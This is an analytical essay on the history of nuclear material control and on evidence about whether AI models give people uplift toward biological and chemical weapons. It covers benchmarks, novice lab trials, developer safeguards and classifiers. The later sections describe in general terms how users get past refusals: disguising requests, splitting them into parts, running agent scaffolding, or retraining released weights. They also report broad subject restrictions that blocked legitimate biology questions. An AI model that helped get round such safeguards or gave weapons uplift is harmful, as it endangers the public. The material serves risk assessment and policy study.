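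Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. By mid-1946, they write, the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement, and both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan without a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two countries. They seem right about the outcome, since Stalin's determination was probably enough to defeat the plan, and the American timetable gave him a respectable reason to refuse it. Baruch's fight over the veto probably changed the arguments more than the result.

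### Whether the reasoning failed too

The consultants had argued that nations would get reliable warning of cheating if they gave up dangerous activities. Governments would not give those activities up, so the talks failed and the Authority never owned a mine or ran a plant. There is therefore no evidence about whether illegal operations would have been easy to spot or whether strategic balance would have discouraged a seizure.

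The talks do count against another part of the consultants' reasoning, that international ownership could remove the national rivalry that they expected to wreck inspection. Rival governments had to agree to the Authority before it could remove their rivalry, and it required them to give up more than inspection did. A government that would not let foreigners check its mines was unlikely to let them own the mines. The consultants saw that timing and politics might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but left that to negotiators. Wu faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

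The consultants compared inspection as it would work in practice with an Authority that they assumed governments had already accepted. This makes their case against inspection less useful as a guide to policy, even if every criticism they made was correct, because a weaker system that governments will join may give more security than a stronger one that they refuse.

### The episode in writing on AI governance

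Writers on AI governance draw different lessons from the plan, depending largely on why they think it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz covers, think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe are less hopeful that better terms would be enough, but they find it encouraging that governments seriously discussed such a radical plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and revive the idea of international control for new technologies. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the comparison "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular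 industries. An essay from RWTH Aachen University, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that states ended up with the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. Writers also disagree about whether AI has anything like uranium. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that effective controls have mostly focused on physical things, and several proposals would treat advanced computer chips as the material to control. Hatz notes that even supporters of this idea acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controlling them may achieve little once somebody has released a trained model.

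## Whether plants that make bomb material can be found and stopped

The consultants, who had just toured Oak Ridge, took as their fifth premise that a bomb programme was too large and unusual for a government to hide. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, describes the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and had forty-four acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. According to Nuclear Policy 101, such a plant would have taken at least a year to build and nearly another year to produce its first gram of weapons-grade uranium.

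The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably stay huge, but added in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that this was "not a law of nature".

Governments rejected the Authority, and with it the proposed rule that any national enrichment plant would be illegal. Since then, anyone worried about a neighbour's programme has had to find any plants the neighbour has not declared and judge what the declared ones are for.

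### What governments built instead

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments hand some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but governments never gave it much material, let alone a monopoly. It came to promote nuclear power and carry out inspections.

IAEA inspections became nearly worldwide through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire a bomb and agreed to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which many governments take to include enrichment. A member can leave on three months' notice.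 By 2014 only Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and newly independent South Sudan were outside the treaty, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA.

This is close to the system of national plants and international inspectors that the consultants had rejected.

Without the international monopoly that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed, supplier countries try to control weapons materials by restricting exports. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export listed nuclear equipment only under safeguards and withhold most technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In 1992 they added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and high-strength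 metals. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to have export controls and to outlaw private trafficking.

Fuel-supply schemes are meant to remove the excuse for a national enrichment plant. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor, and a country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can apply to buy from it. This fuel bank is the nearest existing thing to the Authority, but demand for such schemes has been weak because most countries are content with the commercial market. A government that wants its own plant can still call it insurance against a cutoff. Even if enrichment at home costs three times the market price, nuclear electricity costs less than 10% more. A plant that supplies one commercial power reactor can also make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

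### Significant quantities

Safeguards work like a bank audit. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how its plants are laid out. Plant operators record every movement of the material. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

The agency aims at the "timely detection" of the loss of a significant quantity. It defines this as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make one bomb. Timely means soon enough for other governments to act before the material is in a weapon, so the traditional deadlines are shorter for material that needs less work:

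| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking the material. An IAEA finding, like the consultants' danger signals, only gives other countries time to respond.

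Keeping track of plutonium by measuring it becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty by the end of the year is 80 kilograms. That is ten "significant quantities," each roughly enough for one bomb. Cameras and seals partly make up for this uncertainty.

In most countries, national rivalry has not wrecked inspection, although the consultants predicted that it would wreck any system that relied on it. Germany, Japan and Canada have let inspectors into their plants for decades without treating each visit as an insult. The IAEA covers the world with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the consultants estimated a single diffusion plant would need. Their prediction has been much more accurate for the few governments that wanted a bomb or were in open conflict with the United States.

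### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-supplied reactor there in June 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. Its main method used large electromagnets. The United States had used the same method at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, then given it up as too expensive and declassified it. In 1987 Iraq also started a centrifuge programme, which made little progress until a few disaffected German engineers helped.

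The inspectors who came to Tuwaitha to check declared material saw only the declared buildings, although some of the secret work was done at the same site. Thousands of people worked on Iraq's programme for most of a decade, but it was exposed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit UN inspectors. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Allied bombing had missed much of the programme because the planners did not know where it was.

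Iraq is the best evidence against the fifth premise. Its magnets were bulky and used a great deal of power, yet foreign governments failed to recognise what it was doing. Argentina had already surprised them in November 1983 by announcing a secret enrichment plant that used gaseous diffusion, though on a small scale. The consultants could have replied that Iraq was still short of a bomb and that its large plants might have attracted notice once they were all running, but that warning would have come late.

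After Iraq, the IAEA relied less on what governments declared. Inspectors began wiping surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles can reveal what a plant has enriched. In countries that accept the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and first let inspectors in in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times, so it might have had more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that American satellite photographs suggested were stores for waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

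In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium plants. The freeze collapsed in 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Other governments therefore had more than thirteen years' warning before North Korea's first test. They tried sanctions and aid, and the United States considered bombing the plants in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. The consultants had said little about who would act on a danger signal, which turned out to be the main difficulty in North Korea.

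North Korea also hid a plant at Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear site. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall there, which their hosts said held 2,000 working centrifuges.

### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas very fast, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Physicists suggested the idea in 1919, and the Manhattan Project tried it but gave up because the machines were unreliable. Soviet engineers and a captured Austrian, Gernot Zippe, made it practical after the war. It is now the main commercial method of enrichment.

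By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Per square foot, a centrifuge plant uses about as much power as a restaurant, roughly a sixtieth of what a diffusion plant needs. From outside, it can look like any other light industrial building. The consultants had wanted the Authority to watch for unusual demand for electricity, but this would have been little help in finding a small centrifuge plant.

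Enrichment could become even easier to hide, although new methods often disappoint. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the American laser enrichment programme ended in 1999 after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion in spending.

### Whether export controls can stop a state that builds its own

R. Scott Kemp, the nuclear engineer who also led the 2024 article on reactor fuel, thinks the centrifuge has undermined the policy of controlling technology. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he bases this view on a history of 21 centrifuge programmes and conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

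The basic enrichment machine is half a century old, and ordinary manufacturing has long since surpassed the then-advanced tools needed to make it. Nearly any state could therefore build one without foreign help and without materials that export controls can block. According to Kemp, once-secret American and British government studies support this. The historical record does too: Jenkins counts thirteen of the twenty states in the study as having built enrichment plants without outside help. A small plant is also very hard to detect. Kemp concludes that export controls cannot stop a competent government, and that policy should concentrate on why governments want the bomb.

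If Kemp is right, the consultants' ban on national enrichment could not have worked for long either, because such a ban works only to the extent that prohibited plants can be found.

According to Kemp, controls still force a government to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, and they can keep it from building the best ones. A state also has to know how to run a research programme, and Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Jenkins agrees with most of this and argues that much of the political organisation Kemp asks for already exists in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

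The count of thirteen is weaker evidence than it appears, because it includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp as writing that the necessary resources are within reach of "many or most of today's developing countries", but this is partly an inference from what richer countries did decades ago. An enrichment plant is also only one part of a weapons programme. A government must still get uranium, turn it into gas, design a weapon and recruit people, and any of these steps can reveal the programme. The consultants' premise was about the whole effort, and the centrifuge shrinks only enrichment, which used to be the largest part.

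### The Khan network and Libya

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked on centrifuges for the European company Urenco in the 1970s and took copies of its designs home. Pakistan used the designs to make the uranium for its first bombs. Khan later sold parts and drawings to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq turned down his offer because it suspected a trap.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed its customers down, although many people regarded it as proof that anyone could now buy a bomb programme. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they came without the designers' tacit knowledge, such as why they had chosen a particular material or dimension. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimates that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, while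 countries that designed simpler ones themselves took an average of two. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how.

The sales also helped intelligence agencies, which learned what to look for because all the customers used the same parts. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They let the network run until 2003, when they tracked parts from the factory onto the German-owned ship *BBC China* and had it stopped on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December and let the Americans take most of the equipment away.

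Montgomery calls the overall result of the centrifuge's spread a success for nonproliferation. That seems generous, since Pakistan used centrifuges to get its bomb and North Korea was probably making its own version of an improved Pakistani model by 2009. But Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test used plutonium, so Khan did little to hasten that test.

Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Montgomery's best cases are governments that had to buy equipment from abroad, whereas Kemp is writing about those that can make it themselves. Export controls worked well against Libya because it could make very little for itself. They would work much less well against a country whose engineers were good enough that it didn't need to place suspicious orders.

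Montgomery expects newer technologies, including AI, to have little net effect for similar reasons. AI might help engineers develop centrifuge parts quickly, but it might also help analysts find where somebody is making them. This forecast depends on tacit knowledge and good management remaining as hard to acquire as they have been.

### Iran

Iran got its first centrifuge drawings and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and kept the programme secret for fifteen years. In August 2002 an exile group revealed a large plant under construction at Natanz. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another one inside a mountain near Qom. Spies or dissidents, rather than routine inspections, exposed both plants.

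Iran has always said its programme is peaceful, and the treaty allows peaceful enrichment. Governments therefore spent two decades arguing about what Iran meant to do with its plants, the kind of argument the consultants had wanted to make unnecessary. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited enrichment and added inspections. The United States left it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but that morning Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of the month.

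Inspectors have never seen the Isfahan plant. In November 2026 the agency told its members in a confidential report that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status, or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) adds that Iran has withheld the design plans. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had come under attack, but nobody outside the country has been able to verify this claim.

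The uranium is the more urgent problem. By the IAEA's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. At 60%, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In its report of 1 September 2026, the agency could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said in March that the Isfahan tunnels held a significant share of it. The agency aims to detect a loss of such material within one month, but by December 2026 it had not counted the stock for almost eighteen months.

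The Bushehr power station was an exception. Grossi told the Security Council in October that verification was continuing there. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported that the United States and European governments pressed Iran in November to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that the Supreme Leader had not authorised talks. He also said that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged plants, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster Press TV.

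Iran could no longer hide its programme after 2002, and two governments eventually used force against it. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also ended the inspections that showed where the uranium was. If Iran still has a small working enrichment plant, or can build one, that uranium would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

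Ten countries have built nuclear weapons and nine still have them, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. South Africa is the only country to have given up bombs it had built itself, although Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned Soviet ones in the 1990s.

As far as the public record shows, none of the nine countries built a bomb without arousing suspicion first, but suspicion stopped none of them. American officials realised in 1960 that Israel was building a large reactor at Dimona, and they knew in the late 1970s what Pakistan was doing, about twenty years before it tested. The fifth premise therefore looks fairly sound if it means that others will eventually notice a national effort, but it is much less reliable about individual plants. American visitors to Dimona in the 1960s never found the underground plant that separated the plutonium.

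Other governments did stop some programmes at an earlier stage. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to drop a planned purchase of a French plutonium separation plant. It later made Taiwan shut down a secret programme after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed it. Without alliances, Washington would have had little to threaten either government with, and if they had already had the plants, the pressure might have come too late. So it is hard to credit the result to material control or alliances alone.

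Countries that already have the means to make fissile material are a better test. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants, and none has a bomb, so a lack of material cannot be holding them back today. Montgomery thinks a lack of clear motive kept Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea, and limited the efforts of Brazil and Argentina. In the MIT interview, Kemp suggests that most states that could build a bomb value their economic and security ties more than having one, and he credits the norm against nuclear weapons as well. Jenkins thinks treaty members do not want an arms race with their neighbours.

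Material control matters most for governments that want the bomb but are badly placed to make it, such as Libya's and Iraq's. Hymans (2012), in *Achieving nuclear ambitions*, blames bad management for the failures and delays of the later weapons projects. Export controls probably made these problems worse, since badly run programmes are the least able to cope without bought parts. Delay alone can also be enough. Brazil and Argentina lost interest after their military governments fell, and South Africa dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending.

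Safeguards may also reduce the desire for a bomb, because a government that trusts the inspectors' reports on its neighbour has less reason to start its own programme. If so, counting only the programmes that inspectors caught would undervalue safeguards. Jenkins wrote in 2014 that only nine treaty members were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up well short of a weapon. The nine cannot include North Korea, which joined the treaty, broke it and left to build bombs.

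The strongest evidence that controlling fissile material works is that no terrorist group or other non-state organisation is known to have made a nuclear weapon. Alliances and treaties do not explain this, because they do not bind such groups. Some groups have wanted a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for uranium in Australia, and al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material. Neither could have run an enrichment plant or a reactor, so they depended on theft or the black market. The largest publicly known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in 1994, were of about three kilograms each. However, few groups have seriously tried to get fissile material, and nobody knows how much stolen material the police have missed.

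## How far AI has lowered the knowledge barrier in biology and chemistry

Chemical and biological weapons require no fissile material, so preventing groups from making them has depended more on those groups' lack of skill than it has with nuclear weapons. If AI systems now give expert knowledge to anyone who asks, the consultants' first premise that such knowledge will spread may hold more strongly for these weapons than it did for the bomb.

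How far AI lowers the knowledge barrier depends on what people could already learn without it. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, might help people with no training, while specialised design tools are useful mainly to experts. Nearly all the published evidence concerns biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released that September, explains that the company gives priority to biological tests because the possible harm is greater, and that it uses the results to judge chemical risks as well.

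### What people could already learn

Laboratory skills in biology are far more common than experience of bomb-making was in 1946. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites an official estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year about 7,500 students, some of them in high school, enter a competition to engineer living things. Journals, open databases and videos explain the standard methods.

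Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and adapting a procedure to new equipment takes months to years. Working out why an experiment failed when no manual describes the problem takes years of experience.

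Governments cannot withdraw information that is already in libraries, and people were learning the easier skills long before AI existed. AI models would therefore make the most difference if they could supply the judgement that takes years to acquire.

### Scores on expert questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure that judgement. Virologists with doctorates, or close to finishing them, wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22% on the test.

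METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Newer models have done better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, gives scores of 58% for that model and 56% for Astra.

OpenAI ran three more tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Astra refuses many questions that might help someone make a weapon, so OpenAI also calculated what it would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer:

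| Test | Expert benchmark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice (60) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36% | 48% | 63% |

For the tacit knowledge test, the benchmark is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question. For the other three tests, it is the score that about one in five experts matched or beat. Astra clearly passed two of the four benchmarks. It passed the tacit knowledge benchmark only if every question it refused is counted as correct, which is surely too generous. A multiple-choice test can also cover only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words.

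These scores are good evidence that the models know a great deal about laboratory problems. They are weaker evidence that a beginner can use that knowledge, because an expert wrote each question and included the details that matter, which a beginner would have to notice without help.

### Novices at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could get useful answers out of the models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered mostly multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding problems, and most did one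 task, either with or without AI. The models dated from 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts, who could use the internet but not AI, on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues think this means the novices used the models badly, but it also means a participant could have done well by copying the model's answer without understanding it. For multiple-choice questions, the study is therefore partly another test of the models. It is better evidence that novices can get expert answers than that they can act on them.

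### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether people can act on AI models' answers, conducted in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. Developers' safety filters were off, so refusals were not the main obstacle.

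Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks without instructions or a teacher. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, against 55% in the other group, but chance could explain a difference of that size. For almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked, more people reached it in the AI group than in the other group.

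Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and skilled forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' forecasts were 12% and 27%, also far too high. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

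The trial is more useful for ruling out a very large effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well below the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on desk-based tasks, although the two studies measured different things.

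More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, although experts had expected this skill to be difficult without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The internet had evidently lowered some of the barrier already, without AI.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the real obstacle. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, questioned this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after studying the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked mainly at a task that began with a puzzle on paper, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17.

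The original analysis may have overstated how often people in the AI group failed for lack of hands-on skill. It counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12, or 21%, succeeded in the laboratory. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been 12 out of 29, or 41%.

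The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, a good part of the failure seems to have come from the models' wrong advice, which developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

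### Production and delivery

Sceptics have a stronger argument, which is that the trial left out much of the work of making a weapon. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Someone making a weapon would also have to produce enough of the agent, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, all without attracting attention. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, and a lack of it slowed nuclear programmes even when they had stolen documents.

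Anthropic's tests support the sceptics. The company asked specialists to develop weapon scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that would not refuse such requests. They found the model very good at literature review and high-level planning, but it also made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave figures for yield and dose that turned out to be guesses. Its answers tended to be reassuring about practical obstacles until users challenged them. Experts usually caught such errors, but people who knew too little to object carried them forward. When some of Anthropic's science fellows tried the exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

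Jia and colleagues reply that sceptics use "tacit knowledge" to mean two very different things, expert judgement and basic laboratory skill. They consider only expert judgement a real barrier, and they say the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skill. Outsiders cannot easily check this last claim, since nobody should publish the details. The trial's results for cell culture support their argument, but its results for the whole sequence of tasks do not. About 94% of participants failed to complete the sequence, even with up to 156 hours in a stocked laboratory.

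Tacit knowledge is probably still a serious obstacle for a lone beginner. It has become less dependable because models have been improving quickly at troubleshooting, the part that people could not get from a manual. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Experts and specialised tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on gene and protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A typical tool predicts how a change to a protein will affect its function, so drug researchers can run fewer experiments. It is of little use to a beginner, because someone still has to make and test the altered protein. Similar tools in chemistry can propose toxic molecules as well as medicines.

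General-purpose AI models are taking over some of this work, either by making the predictions themselves or by running the specialised tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which can use software and carry out several steps without human help, on a set of biology tasks and found that they matched or exceeded experts on some of them. Its developers withheld the wording of one task, which involved getting past DNA suppliers' checks, because they considered it too risky to publish.

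OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models could help experts create new biological weapons, and both concluded in September 2026 that their models had not reached that point. Astra stayed below OpenAI's threshold on all four of its current tests, which mostly involve predicting the effects of genetic changes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and no expert who tested it rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic was less comfortable about the previous model, Mythos 5, which it wrote could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

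AI may help most when an expert moves into a neighbouring field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes this as using AI as a bridge. Anthropic tested this with a harmless problem, protecting a crop against an engineered fungus. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI. Two teams had expertise in plant disease and three did not, yet the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Five teams are too few to prove much, and none had to make its plan work in a laboratory.

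The evidence on chemistry is even thinner. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1. Two compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a score of zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

### What the developers could not rule out

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In the summary of its report, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached this threshold, but in the detailed section it writes that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it treats the model as having reached the threshold to be conservative.

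OpenAI gave Astra its "High" rating in biology and chemistry for similar reasons, and noted that further laboratory trials might change its assessment. In 2025 it had given the same rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, without "definitive evidence" that the system could help novices. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several other developers have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their systems would help novices.

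The companies made these decisions under uncertainty, and people sometimes mistake them for findings that novices can now build weapons. A company that waited for proof might not get it until an attack happened. But the companies are also judging their own products. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, asked for independent risk assessments and larger tests with human participants.

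### How a model differs from a leaked document

An AI model can answer questions such as why an experiment failed, as often as the user asks and at whatever level they need. Soviet scientists could not get such answers from Klaus Fuchs's sketch of the American bomb. However, an AI model is less trustworthy than a genuine blueprint, because it may confidently give a wrong answer that a beginner cannot recognise as wrong.

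A developer can limit what people get from an AI model hosted on its own computers, because users must send their questions there. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, just as nobody could recall the atomic bomb secrets once Klaus Fuchs had passed them to the Soviet Union.

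| | Leaked document | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow-up questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses dangerous requests | No | Usually, though some users get round the refusals | Only until somebody retrains the model |
| Owner can see how people use it | No | Yes | No |
| Owner can withdraw it | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company controls a hosted model. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each conversation and send questions on restricted topics to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions restricted, accepting that this would frustrate doctors, students and scientists. In August 2026 it retrained the classifiers, which cut redirected biology questions by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, but life science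 professionals can apply for freer access.

Anthropic restricts whole subjects because it often cannot tell a harmful request from a beneficial one. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. The consultants' ban on national uranium plants was similar in that it applied whatever a plant's purpose. Vetting scientists means judging motives again, but companies seem to have no other way to let them do their work.

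The company can also look for patterns in what people ask. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, though no law required it to. The cases show that monitoring can catch worrying use, but not how much it misses. A hosted model can also be withdrawn from all users. In June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

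Safeguards on hosted models sometimes fail. In the desk study, which used models from 2025, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be relevant to weapons. Users can disguise a request or break it into harmless-looking parts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can produce help that the model alone would have refused. Anthropic describes the remaining risk of catastrophe as low but not negligible. It also has to guard the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without these safeguards.

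A developer that releases weights deliberately gives up most of this control. There are good reasons to release them, since researchers can then study the model closely and users do not have to depend on a foreign company or send it their data. But people can retrain a released model to stop refusing, often cheaply, and the developer cannot see them do it or take back the copies. So far the best open models have been less capable than the best hosted ones. If open models become as good at biology as today's hosted models, anyone who can run one will be able to get that level of help even if hosted models refuse to give it.

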